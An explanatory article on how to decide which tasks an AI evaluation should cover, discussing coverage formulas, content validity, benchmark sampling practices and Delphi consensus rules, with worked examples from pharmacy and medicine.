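# Expert consensus methods for deciding which tasks an AI evaluation should cover

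## What it means for an evaluation to cover a field of work

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do. The most familiar form is the benchmark, a set of problems with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and policymakers use benchmarks too. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) cites the EU's AI Act and the British government's testing software as examples of this use in policy.

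Some benchmarks test a narrow skill such as school arithmetic, while others support broader claims about work, such as that a system can do much of what a paralegal or a hospital pharmacist does. No test can include everything a pharmacist does, so someone has to choose the tasks, and that choice limits what the score can mean even if the scoring is careful.

Experts can choose the tasks for an evaluation in several ways. A Delphi panel rates candidate tasks anonymously over several rounds. In a job-task analysis, people who work in an occupation report what they do and how much each task matters. Occupational databases such as O\*NET, which the US Department of Labor maintains, provide ready-made lists of tasks. Deployment logs, which record what people ask AI systems to do, provide another list to check the experts' choices against.

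### Tasks, test items and the target domain

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable goal and result, such as drafting a discharge summary for a patient leaving hospital. A test item is one concrete problem that an evaluator gives to an AI system, such as a particular patient's notes with an instruction to draft the summary. Each item represents all or part of a task. The target domain is the whole set of tasks to which the evaluation's score is meant to apply. Coverage is the share of the target domain that the test items represent, measured at a stated level of detail and with stated weights.

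*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats the items in any benchmark as a sample from its domain, the much larger set of items that its designers could have used. A sample can mislead even when every item in it is sound. The review's example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it copes with larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

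Coverage is distinct from realism, which is how closely an item resembles the work. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick treated choosing tasks as a sampling problem and simulating them faithfully as a problem of representation. For an OECD chapter, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had raters judge 36 AI benchmarks, competitions and datasets on both coverage and realism. The raters judged about 80% to be realistic and about 27% to have biased coverage, so at least a few must have been both. The 27% figure is uncertain because the raters were students of AI and coverage was among the features they agreed on least. They disagreed partly because the published descriptions often lacked the information needed to judge coverage.

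Realism can also reduce coverage, because realistic items take longer to build, run and mark. Messick described the resulting conflict between examining a few tasks in depth and covering the domain broadly.

Difficulty is a separate property, and many benchmark authors select for it. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks written by experts, requires prompts that are typical and frequent in each profession, but keeps only those that challenge the strongest current models. These requirements conflict because the difficulty filter removes common tasks that models already handle well, so the remaining prompts represent the hard part of the profession. They are suitable for ranking models, but give a poor estimate of how much of the profession's work a model can do.

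### Content validity, and the case against the term

People who write school and licensing examinations faced this problem long before AI. Their name for a test's success in representing its domain is content validity, and the evidence for it comes mostly from expert judgment. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, break it into four elements:

- **Domain definition:** the test's authors write down what the domain includes, and independent experts check the description against their own understanding of the field.
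- **Domain representation:** the items, taken together, cover the domain as the authors defined it.
- **Domain relevance:** each item belongs to the domain and is not merely adjacent to it.
- **Appropriate test development:** the authors review items for accuracy, try them out and look for features that disadvantage some test-takers for irrelevant reasons.

In a typical study, experts match each item to a content area without being told which area it is meant for. Other studies ask experts to rate how well each item fits. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten experts and cite a rule of thumb that an item passes if seven of ten judge that it fits its objective.

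The objection to treating expert judgments of coverage as evidence of validity is that they examine only the items. For Messick, validity belongs to the meaning of scores, which also depend on who responds and in what circumstances. Anne Fitzpatrick's *The Meaning of Content Validity* concluded that experts who compare items with a domain cannot establish what a response shows, because they do not look at responses. A mathematics test, for example, may match the syllabus perfectly and still measure reading ability. Fitzpatrick proposed dropping the term "content validity" and speaking of "content representativeness", "content relevance" and "domain clarity". The problem is especially serious in AI evaluation because a model's training data may include the test items. The model can then score highly by recall, even on a perfectly representative test.

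Kevin Murphy argued in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things* (2009) that how closely a hiring test's content matches the job's content has little if any bearing on how well the test predicts performance. One likely reason is that people who do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others, so a test with quite different content may predict nearly as well.

Defenders of the term concede part of this argument. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond accept Messick's logic but regard the dispute as one about names, since someone still has to show that the content represents what the test is supposed to measure. Fitzpatrick accepts this point. If an algebra test leaves out trigonometry problems that the textbook contains, there is less reason to interpret its score as skill in all of the textbook's algebra. Linn, in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, held that content validity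 is important but not sufficient.

That position seems right for AI, where Murphy's finding is weaker than in hiring because it depends on a regularity among people that evaluators cannot assume for models. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on different sets of items that addressed the same use. On questions about Hinduism, models that ranked near the top on one benchmark fell almost to the bottom on items from another. The result is only suggestive, because the items differed in format as well as content and there were only eight models. Still, it counts against assuming that a model that does well on the tasks in a test will do equally well on those left out. A broad claim about a field of work needs good coverage as well as other evidence.

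Expert judgment is still needed. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) observes that anyone can question a test's content validity, but that people with relevant expertise are often best placed to do so.

### Three different target domains

The target domain of an evaluation of "legal work" or "software engineering" could be the work people do, the work they hand to AI, or the work where failure does serious harm. These overlap, but each calls for different tasks, or at least different weights. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, starts from what people do in their occupations. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) starts from what people hand to AI. It sorts 44,019 real user requests by topic and gives each topic the same share of its 100 tasks as it had of the requests. The tasks came from experienced specialists who were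 asked to make them highly challenging, so the benchmark matches users' requests in topic but not in difficulty. *JobBench* (2026) selects tasks partly by what workers say they would like to automate, which may differ from what they currently delegate.

A test can represent one of these domains well and another badly. Diddee and colleagues describe a benchmark that reports a single score for debugging code, although almost all its items concern syntax errors, the slips of spelling and punctuation that stop a program from running. Suppose a company's programmers send an AI assistant 100 debugging requests a week, and 90 of them are about syntax errors. A test with the same proportions would closely represent those requests. But the programmers may spend most of their own debugging time tracing faults that customers have reported, which the test hardly covers. If the test also has no items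 on security flaws, it is an even worse guide to debugging in which a mistake could expose customers' data. Its score would then support a claim about everyday assistance but not one about safety.

### Computing coverage

Let the target domain contain N tasks. For each task i, let cᵢ be 1 if at least one test item touches it and 0 otherwise. Unweighted coverage is the plain proportion:

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

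Tasks are rarely of equal weight. If wᵢ is the weight of task i, weighted coverage is:

C_w = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_Nc_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

A hypothetical office administrator has ten tasks, each rated from 1 to 5 for importance based on how much damage a mistake would do.

| Task | Times per week | Importance | In the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine email | 40 | 2 | Yes |
| Schedule meetings | 20 | 2 | Yes |
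| Write up meeting notes | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| Draft letters | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| Update personnel records | 6 | 4 | No |
| Pay supplier invoices | 5 | 5 | No |
| Check contracts before signature | 4 | 5 | No |
| Reconcile expenses | 2 | 4 | No |
| Answer requests for personal data | 2 | 5 | No |
| Enter payroll changes | 1 | 4 | No |
| **Total** | **100** | **36** | **4 of 10** |

The test covers 4/10 = 40% of the field by count, (40 + 20 + 12 + 8)/100 = 80% by frequency, and (2 + 2 + 2 + 3)/36 = 25% by importance. A benchmark's author could truthfully publish any of these figures.

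The gap matters because the score doesn't measure success on tasks the test omits. Let s be the system's average success on the tasks in the test, using the same weights. Without information about the other tasks, its success across the whole domain could lie anywhere from C_w × s, if it fails all of them, to C_w × s + (1 − C_w), if it succeeds at all of them. If a system succeeds 90% of the time on each of the four tasks in the test, its success over the whole job lies between 72% and 92% when weighted by frequency. Weighted by importance, it lies between 22.5% and 97.5%, a range so wide that it is almost uninformative. Anyone who wants a narrower range must argue that the missing tasks resemble the tested ones.

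Coverage also depends on how finely one divides the work. Suppose "answer routine email" is split into four kinds of message, each arriving ten times a week, and the test contains only one of them. Coverage by count drops from 40% (4/10) to about 31% (4/13), and coverage by frequency drops from 80% to 50%, even though the test is the same. The definition therefore requires a stated level of detail.

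The formulas also don't account for how many items each task receives. A test with 97 email items and one item for each of the other three tasks has the same coverage as a balanced test, but its average score depends almost entirely on the email items.

### How benchmark authors choose tasks in practice

In the fullest review of current practice, Bean and colleagues searched papers from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The most common sources of items were writing new ones by hand (43.3%) and reusing data from existing benchmarks (42.6%). Many benchmarks combined several methods of selecting items.

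| Method of selection | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a space of tasks and pick strategically within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep whatever meets stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take what is readily available | 39.3% or 27.0% | 12.3% |
| Random: define a space of tasks and draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling. Its results section reports that 12.3% relied on convenience alone and "another 27.0%" did so in part, a total of 39.3%, but its recommendations give the share as 27.0%. Both figures are more than a quarter. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those from specialist venues, so the proportions may differ for tests of professional work.

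Tasks chosen for convenience can still be chosen carefully. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compared software that decides which AI model should handle a request, using 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing. The authors could host only two of WebArena's sites, which cut the available tasks from 812 to 367, and they took the first 100 in file order so that others could reproduce the selection. They state that the results do not generalise to the whole of WebArena. Quoting the score without that warning would falsely imply that it covers the full benchmark.

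Across many benchmarks, such choices leave some uses with more test items than others. Diddee and colleagues built a tool to search about 70,000 items and used it to look for examples of closely related uses. An AI judge rated 87% of the items retrieved for writing functions in Python as relevant, compared with 10% for Go. A "coding" score based on these items mostly measures performance in a few popular languages.

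Quality checklists have given little weight to coverage. Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. The 14 design criteria include involving domain experts and describing intended uses, but none addresses what share of a domain the items cover. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) comes closer by proposing that authors report the work activity a benchmark represents, the setting, the work product it requires and the result it evaluates. Readers could then see where a claim goes beyond what the benchmark tested.

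Asking practitioners for tasks is an obvious way to cover a field of work, but it is difficult. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, used questionnaires that asked people to describe a task, supply the files and specify the finished product. Few of the replies became benchmark tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. A small group of trained annotators wrote most of the tasks instead, drawing on Reddit discussions, online tutorials and their own daily work.

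## How a Delphi panel selects tasks

In a Delphi panel, the same experts fill in a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and fill it in again, usually for two or three rounds in all. The method depends on this kind of follow-up, which OSWorld 2.0's questionnaires rarely got. To select tasks, the experts rate a list of candidates and the organisers apply a consensus rule, a threshold for counting ratings as agreement.

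### Origin and main features

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. Khodyakov (2023) describes its purpose as obtaining a reliable expert consensus, often as a substitute for missing empirical evidence. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) reports an experiment that used detailed questionnaires with controlled feedback between them. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, each asking for a more refined estimate. The organisers invited anyone whose answer lay outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) to defend or reconsider it.

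Khodyakov lists four features of a Delphi panel: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to participants and a statistical summary of the group's response. They address faults in committees that Dalkey describes in *Delphi*: dominant members sway the rest, much of the talk is irrelevant and people feel pressure to agree. Panel members don't learn who gave which answer, although the organisers usually know, and they can change their minds privately between rounds. The organisers control the feedback, which is typically the spread of ratings and some of the reasons for them. The result is calculated from everyone's final ratings rather than based on a chair's sense of the meeting.

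Much of the early work at RAND concerned predictions and estimates, which researchers could later check against the facts. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that answers usually started far apart and drew closer with each round. A list of tasks has no comparable right answer, so convergence is harder to interpret, especially as some panellists may simply be conforming. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

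In two related methods, the experts meet. In the nominal group technique, members write down ideas in silence, present them one at a time, discuss them and then vote privately. A group can finish in one session, but everyone knows who proposed what. The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method began as a way to judge when a medical procedure is suitable. Experts read a review of the evidence, independently rate a set of clinical scenarios from 1 to 9, meet to discuss the ratings and then rate the scenarios again in private. They don't have to agree, and the results include any remaining disagreement.

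In practice, Delphi studies vary in method. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 43% described their method as a "modified" Delphi, but what counted as a modification differed from study to study. Participants met in 16% of the studies.

### From the first list to the last round

Suppose a developer wants to test an AI system on hospital pharmacists' work. The panel's organisers first need a list of candidate tasks. They can ask the panel an open question, such as what a pharmacist does in a working week, or compile the list from job descriptions and earlier research. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 22% of studies began with open questions only, and 66% began with a ready-made list and room for comments. The median ready-made list had 45 items.

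An open question can bring in tasks the organisers would have missed, but someone must then merge and reword the replies, and 62% of the studies did not report how they analysed free text. A ready-made list is quicker, but if it omits a task and panellists cannot add tasks, the omitted task will also be missing from later rounds. The panel could then agree on every item and still produce a test with poor coverage. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) used an approach between these two. Its organisers wrote a report that started from four literature reviews, had the panellists review it, and turned the main findings into statements for them to rate.

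Organisers next choose the panellists, usually for their expertise, and this choice affects which tasks the panel selects. The median panel in the review had 31 members in the first round and 26 in the last, but first-round panels ranged from 4 people to 1,014. Schifano and Niederberger advise having at least ten members from each kind of expert, which may mean inviting five to ten times as many. Mixed panels tend to agree on fewer items than panels drawn from one group, so a high rate of agreement may partly reflect narrow recruitment.

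The panel then rates each task. Five-point scales were the most common in the review (40% of studies), followed by nine-point scales (20%). The wording of the question deserves at least as much care as the scale. "How important is this task?" could refer to how often pharmacists do the task, how much harm a mistake would cause or how useful it would be to hand the task to AI. Each reading corresponds to a different target domain, and panellists who read the question differently may give the same rating for unrelated reasons. Organisers can avoid this by saying which meaning they intend or by asking for a separate rating for each.

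Smaller details of the questionnaire also affect the ratings. The review cites research in which long, abstract statements received more moderate ratings, which could put broadly worded tasks at a disadvantage. It also cites an experiment in which the order of topics changed people's ratings. However, only 2% of the studies reported randomising the order.

Between rounds, nearly all the studies (93%) gave panellists a summary of the group's answers, and 46% also showed them their own previous ratings. Panellists then rate the tasks again, though often only some of them. *Development of a core outcome set for effectiveness trials* used a Delphi panel to choose the outcomes that trials of prescribing in care homes should measure, and sent only the unsettled items to the second round. This keeps the questionnaire short, but, as Schifano and Niederberger point out, nobody can then tell whether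 the early agreement would have lasted.

Finally, the organisers need a rule for stopping. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, continue until enough items reach consensus, or stop when ratings no longer change much. In the review, 30% of studies fixed the number of rounds, 23% stopped on reaching consensus and 9% stopped when ratings were stable. The criterion was unclear in 46%. Just over half of the studies held three rounds, and 36% held two.

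### Three consensus rules applied to the same ratings

Imagine that twelve panellists have given their final ratings to five of the pharmacists' tasks, from 1 (not important) to 9 (critical). The organisers could apply any of three rules:

- **The 75% rule:** keep a task if at least 75% of the panel rate it 7 or higher.
- **The 70/15 rule:** keep a task if at least 70% rate it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rate it 3 or lower. The care-home study used this rule.
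- **The median-and-spread rule:** keep a task if its median rating is at least 7 and its interquartile range is no more than 1.

| Task | Ratings, lowest to highest | 75% rule | 70/15 rule | Median and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a prescription for interactions | 8 8 8 8 8 8 9 9 9 9 9 9 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Explain a new medicine to a patient | 1 2 2 8 8 8 8 9 9 9 9 9 | Keep | Drop | Drop |
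| Prepare a discharge medicines list | 4 5 5 7 7 7 8 8 9 9 9 9 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Update the ward's stock list | 6 6 6 6 7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| Draft a reply to a complaint | 2 2 3 4 5 5 7 7 8 9 9 9 | Drop | Drop | Drop |

With twelve people, thresholds of 70% and 75% both require nine high ratings, because eight is only 67%. The first two rules therefore differ only in how they treat low ratings. The 70/15 rule allows only one rating of 3 or lower, since two would be 17% of the panel. Nine panellists consider explaining a new medicine very important, but three rate it 3 or lower, perhaps because they think a person should do it. Those three ratings are enough to remove the task under the 70/15 rule.

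The median-and-spread rule favors tasks that panelists rate similarly. The interquartile range is the median of the upper six ratings minus the median of the lower six. For the stock list this is 7 − 6 = 1, so the panel keeps the task even though nobody rated it above 7. The discharge list has an interquartile range of 9 − 6 = 3, so the panel drops it, even though half the panelists rated it 8 or 9 and nobody rated it below 4.

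The patient explanation would pass under the RAND/UCLA method. In a panel of this size, ratings count as disagreement only if at least four people rate the task 1 to 3 and at least four rate it 7 to 9. The patient explanation has a median of 8 and only three low ratings.

The choice of rule can therefore change what a test covers even if no one changes a rating. Under the 70/15 rule, the test would include no conversation with patients. Under the median-and-spread rule, it would include stock lists but leave out discharge lists, where a mistake could send someone home with the wrong medicine. If the 75% threshold were raised to 80%, a task would need ten high ratings, and only the prescription check would qualify.

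Small panels also make percentages misleading. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* set a threshold of 70%, which meant 12 of 16 people in the first round, 8 of 11 in the second and 9 of 12 in the third. The effective threshold was therefore 73% to 75%, and one person could decide an item. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated panels of 6 to 50 people and found that, of the nine measures of consensus they tested, panel size most affected the interquartile range, a measure of spread.

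Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, found a similar effect with real ratings. They asked 87 patients awaiting knee replacements to rate the same 19 treatment goals on three scales, in random order. The patients saw no feedback from one another, so the study tested only the rating step of a Delphi. A goal reached consensus if enough patients put it in the top category ("main goal" on the three-point scale, "very important" on the five-point scale, and 7, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale).

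| Threshold | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60% | 16 goals | 14 goals | 18 goals |
| More than 75% | 14 goals | 6 goals | 15 goals |
| More than 80% | 11 goals | 1 goal | 15 goals |
| More than 90% | 4 goals | 0 goals | 11 goals |

These figures come from the first of two surveys, and the second gave a similar pattern. This is partly because the top category covers three points on the nine-point scale but only one point on the others. For example, the goal of gaining strength reached 93% on the nine-point scale, above the 75% threshold, but only 61% on the five-point scale. A report that "75% of experts agreed" therefore means little unless it also gives the scale and the ratings that counted as agreement.

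### The rules that studies actually use

*Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage of agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. Eighty-six studies reported that their panels had reached consensus, though only 42 of those had specified a threshold in advance. Seventy of the 100 stopped after a set number of rounds, and reaching consensus affected the decision to stop in only 23.

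Schifano and Niederberger's later review included only studies that stated a criterion for consensus, so it cannot show whether more researchers now define one. Percentages were still the most common criterion, used in 81% of the studies. The most common thresholds were 70%, 80% and 75%, in that order, and the full range was 40% to 100%. In 12% of the studies, it was unclear how researchers calculated the percentage, for instance which points on the scale they counted. Only 36% reported setting the criterion beforehand, and 61% did not report when they set it.

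The timing matters because organisers who have already seen the ratings can choose the rule that gives the list they prefer. In the pharmacy example, an organiser who wanted the patient explanation in the test could adopt the 75% rule, and one who wanted it out could adopt either of the others. Either organiser could cite published studies to defend the choice.

Reporting guidelines are meant to limit this freedom. Under the CREDES checklist, reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, researchers should define consensus in advance unless the study is exploratory. They should also state what will happen to items between rounds, what will end the process and what they will do if the panel does not agree. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* describes the Delphi study that produced DELPHISTAR, a 2024 guideline. The organisers invited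 1,072 people who had published Delphi studies, and 91 completed the first round. The organisers kept the items that at least 75% of respondents rated 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Following such a guideline makes a panel's decisions easier to check, but does not show that the panel chose the right threshold.

When the items are tasks, it matters how a panel handles those it can't agree on. The care-home study dropped any item without consensus after the second round. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* set a stricter threshold of 85%, but kept the items that failed it and reported them as areas where practitioners differ. Keeping and reporting these items is usually better for an AI evaluation, because a task that divides experts may still be one people do every day, and dropping it silently removes part of the target domain.

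### Choosing content and supplying an answer key

A Delphi panel can decide which tasks an AI evaluation should include, and it can also decide which response to each item is correct. The ratings may look alike in both cases, but disagreement has different consequences. Experts might all agree that the test should cover distressed students, yet disagree on how an AI system should respond to one. Marking responses to that item right or wrong would then be arbitrary.

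Medical educators have long used Delphi panels to choose content. In *Using a Delphi process to establish consensus on emergency medicine clerkship competencies* (Penciner, Langhan and colleagues, 2011), 30 Canadian emergency physicians considered 152 competencies for student placements and cut the list to 62 in two rounds. Comparable studies for language models are scarce. The only one from 2025 or 2026 that appears to come close is *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, March 2026), a paper on the educational values of OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

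Autenrieth began with a half-day workshop at which ten experts discussed what values an AI system must embody for teachers to use it. Analysis of the discussion produced 48 principles in eight areas. In the second round, 23 experts rated each principle from 1 to 9 for importance. Consensus required an interquartile range of no more than 1 and at least 70% of ratings at 8 or 9. This rule, which Autenrieth set in advance, is stricter than any of the three in the pharmacy example.

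Of the 48 items, 29 reached consensus in that round. All seven on learning and the construction of knowledge passed, but none of the four on aesthetic and emotional matters did:

| What the AI system should do | Rated 8 or 9 | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take account of what learners perceive through their senses | 65.2% | 9 | 2.0 |
| Look after learners' emotional well-being | 47.8% | 7 | 2.5 |
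| Spark curiosity and moments of insight | 43.5% | 7 | 3.5 |
| Help learners become fully absorbed ("flow") | 43.5% | 7 | 4.0 |

The item on sensory perceptions failed despite a median rating of 9, the highest possible. Fifteen of the 23 experts rated it 8 or 9, two fewer than the rule required, and the other ratings were too spread out. All three items on preparing learners for advanced AI failed too, although that area also had a median of 9.

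In the third round, 17 experts re-rated six of the 19 contested items, which now had new wording and concrete examples. Two of these items reached consensus, bringing the total to 31. Because the wording had changed and six people had left the panel, it is hard to say how much of this shift came from experts reconsidering. Nearly 88% of individual ratings stayed the same. The experts were also asked how an AI system should provide emotional support. One preferred that it do so directly, eight preferred that it recognise stress and refer the student to a person, and eight thought both approaches mattered, depending on the situation.

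Autenrieth then kept all 48 items, including the 17 that never reached consensus, so the Delphi panel labelled the test's content but did not select it. Each item became three scenarios, one that embodied the principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 chose between every pair of the 144 scenarios, ten times per pair. The paper calls all the items "validated", but reports the model's preferences separately for areas where the experts had agreed and areas where they had not.

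Keeping the contested items was reasonable, because the experts had rated how important it was for an AI system to follow each principle, not whether a test should include it. Although they disagreed about emotional support, evaluators still have reason to examine what a model does when a student is upset. But the disagreement means evaluators cannot mark the model's choice as correct or incorrect, and Autenrieth does not. Even so, "validated" is too strong a word for items that failed the study's own criterion.

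The paper's most striking comparison also needs careful interpretation. GPT-5.1 chose scenarios from the emotional area in 60% of their pairings, the highest rate of any area, and Autenrieth concludes that the model prioritizes a subject experts disagree about. But each area's average includes scenarios that contradict its principles. The worldview area, for instance, includes the scenario the model liked least, which portrays Western culture as superior. The emotional area may have ranked highest partly because the scenarios contradicting its principles were less objectionable.

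Even this study does not choose tasks in the sense of units of work, such as marking an essay or planning a lesson. Other Delphi studies connected with AI have even less to do with choosing tasks. The synthetic-data panel chose measures of privacy for artificial datasets, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) used a panel to set research priorities. Evaluators who want experts to choose test content tend to use quicker methods. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues had 28 physicians submit 73 cases from their hospital's records for a test of emergency medicine. Case conferences then removed 19 cases that lacked information, had no confirmed diagnosis or duplicated another case. The physicians did not rate how well the remaining 54 represented emergency work.

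Delphi answer keys are easier to find, and three studies from the autumn of 2026 use them in different ways. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with a published three-round Delphi of 77 spine surgeons. The surgeons had voted on which details studies of this surgery should report. Items endorsed by at least 75% counted as strong agreement. Items with 50% to 75% went to another round, where they needed at least 66% to count as moderate agreement. The researchers gave each model the 166 items with published results and asked how far it agreed that studies should report them.

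The models ranked the items in roughly the same order as the surgeons, but approved far too many. Each model gave at least 81% of the items one of the top two ratings, and all three endorsed 31 items that fewer than half the surgeons had supported. Changing the format markedly reduced this tendency in two of the models, so the wording of the prompt explains part of it. İyigün and colleagues could see the tendency because they kept the 68 items without consensus. If they had used only the 98 items that the surgeons accepted, a model that approved everything would have looked excellent.

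İyigün and colleagues stress that their reference is expert opinion, not clinical truth, so a model whose answer differs from it is not necessarily wrong. The reference also determines what the test covers. The surgeons considered only what to report, so even perfect agreement with them would be little evidence that a model could help plan an operation.

*Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care* (Sblendorio, Dentamaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 32 prompts about inflammatory bowel disease, using answers written by a five-member Delphi panel as the reference. The research team spent six months developing the prompts, testing models along the way and rewording prompts to bring out differences in performance. As with Xpertbench's difficulty filter, the resulting prompts may not represent nursing work, and the panel's agreement on the answers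 cannot correct that.

For *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their test from a clinical guideline produced by a modified Delphi process. They divided its treatment pathways into separate decisions and wrote 48 fictional patient cases to test them. The experts behind the guideline had voted on whole blocks of each pathway, not on single recommendations, so a block could win broad approval even if many experts doubted one step in it. Qi and colleagues therefore did not treat the vote as support for each answer, and they asked two colorectal surgeons to check the cases independently. The surgeons agreed with each other on every part of the answer in 43 cases, and the original answers stood after discussion of the other five.

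## Why agreement among experts can mislead

When a panel agrees on a list of tasks, its members have given similar ratings. To conclude that the list covers the field of work, one needs an argument like this:

1. The list that the panel rated contained every task that matters.
2. The panellists judged the tasks independently.
3. Their opinions converged because they learned of good reasons to change them.
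4. Therefore, the tasks they agreed on are the right ones for the test.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The conclusion also assumes that evaluators can safely leave out tasks on which experts disagree.

### What the first list leaves out

Organisers who write the first list determine most of what a panel can choose, and they can miss important issues. In a study of American drug policy, published as a chapter of *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), Irene Anne Jillson gave panellists 12 policy statements and asked them to add any important issues. They suggested 46, which the organisers condensed into 16 new statements.

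Asking experts to add items works only if several of them reply, because individual experts' lists are far from complete. Jillson also asked which factors move people from one stage of drug use to the next. The shortest reply listed two factors and the longest just over forty, while the whole panel named 128.

Experts also leave things out because practice makes skills automatic. An experienced surgeon carries out many steps without consciously attending to them and finds them hard to describe. Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview methods for recovering these steps. An analyst takes an expert through a task and asks what they do and decide at each point. Researchers have used these methods to measure how much experts omit when they explain their work in the usual way.

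In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), three colorectal surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers taught a colonoscopy to junior doctors on video. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed the surgeons and compiled a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, such as whether the patient's bowel was clean enough and how hard one could push without causing harm. They then compared both lists with the recordings.

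| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The study had only three surgeons and one analyst, and the checklist came from interviews with the same surgeons. Any step that none of them recalled in the interviews would be missing from the checklist, so the surgeons could have omitted more steps than the study measured.

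*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the neck. The three experts who taught the procedure omitted an average of 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions on a reference list that three other surgeons helped establish. When the teaching experts described the procedure freely in an interview, they covered 20 of its 46 steps. Prompts raised the number to 31. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports that cognitive task analysis produced descriptions of how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery that were about 70% more complete than surgeons' unaided recall.

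These studies measured the steps surgeons left out when asked to describe a particular procedure. They do not show that a surgeon asked to list the job's tasks would forget colonoscopy. The omissions matter more when experts turn an agreed task into test items and marking criteria. Criteria written from memory may list the visible actions but miss the judgments between them, so a system could score well while making poor decisions. Experts with similar training may have learned to do the same steps automatically, so their agreement may not reveal the gap.

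Prompted interviews reduce the problem, but they take a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of a single procedure took about 30 hours. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviews that typically involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months. The interviewers ask about missing information, errors and the most critical step. An evaluator could do this for a few tasks where mistakes are dangerous, but could hardly do it for a whole occupation.

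### Independence and the effect of feedback

Combining many judgments helps because individual errors partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends on how far people make the same errors. Suppose that each of n panellists makes an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two panellists have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the panel's average is:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The panel is therefore only as informative as this number of independent judges:

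n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 30 panellists whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the effective number of independent panellists (n_eff) is 30/9.7, or about 3. Recruiting more people of the same kind would barely help, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. Shared textbooks, employers and professional fashions could produce such a correlation before the first questionnaire goes out.

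Feedback also makes panellists' judgements depend on one another. Anonymity protects panellists from dominant colleagues, but from the second round onwards they know the group's view. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* points out that, in theory, a crowd that repeatedly sees its own estimates can converge on a very poor answer.

Whether convergence improves a judgment depends partly on what the feedback contains. In *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions and could revise their answers after feedback. Giving people individual percentiles worked no better than giving them the group's median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and people changed more of their answers. If panel members exchange only ratings, they have little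 reason to change their own other than how the others rated.

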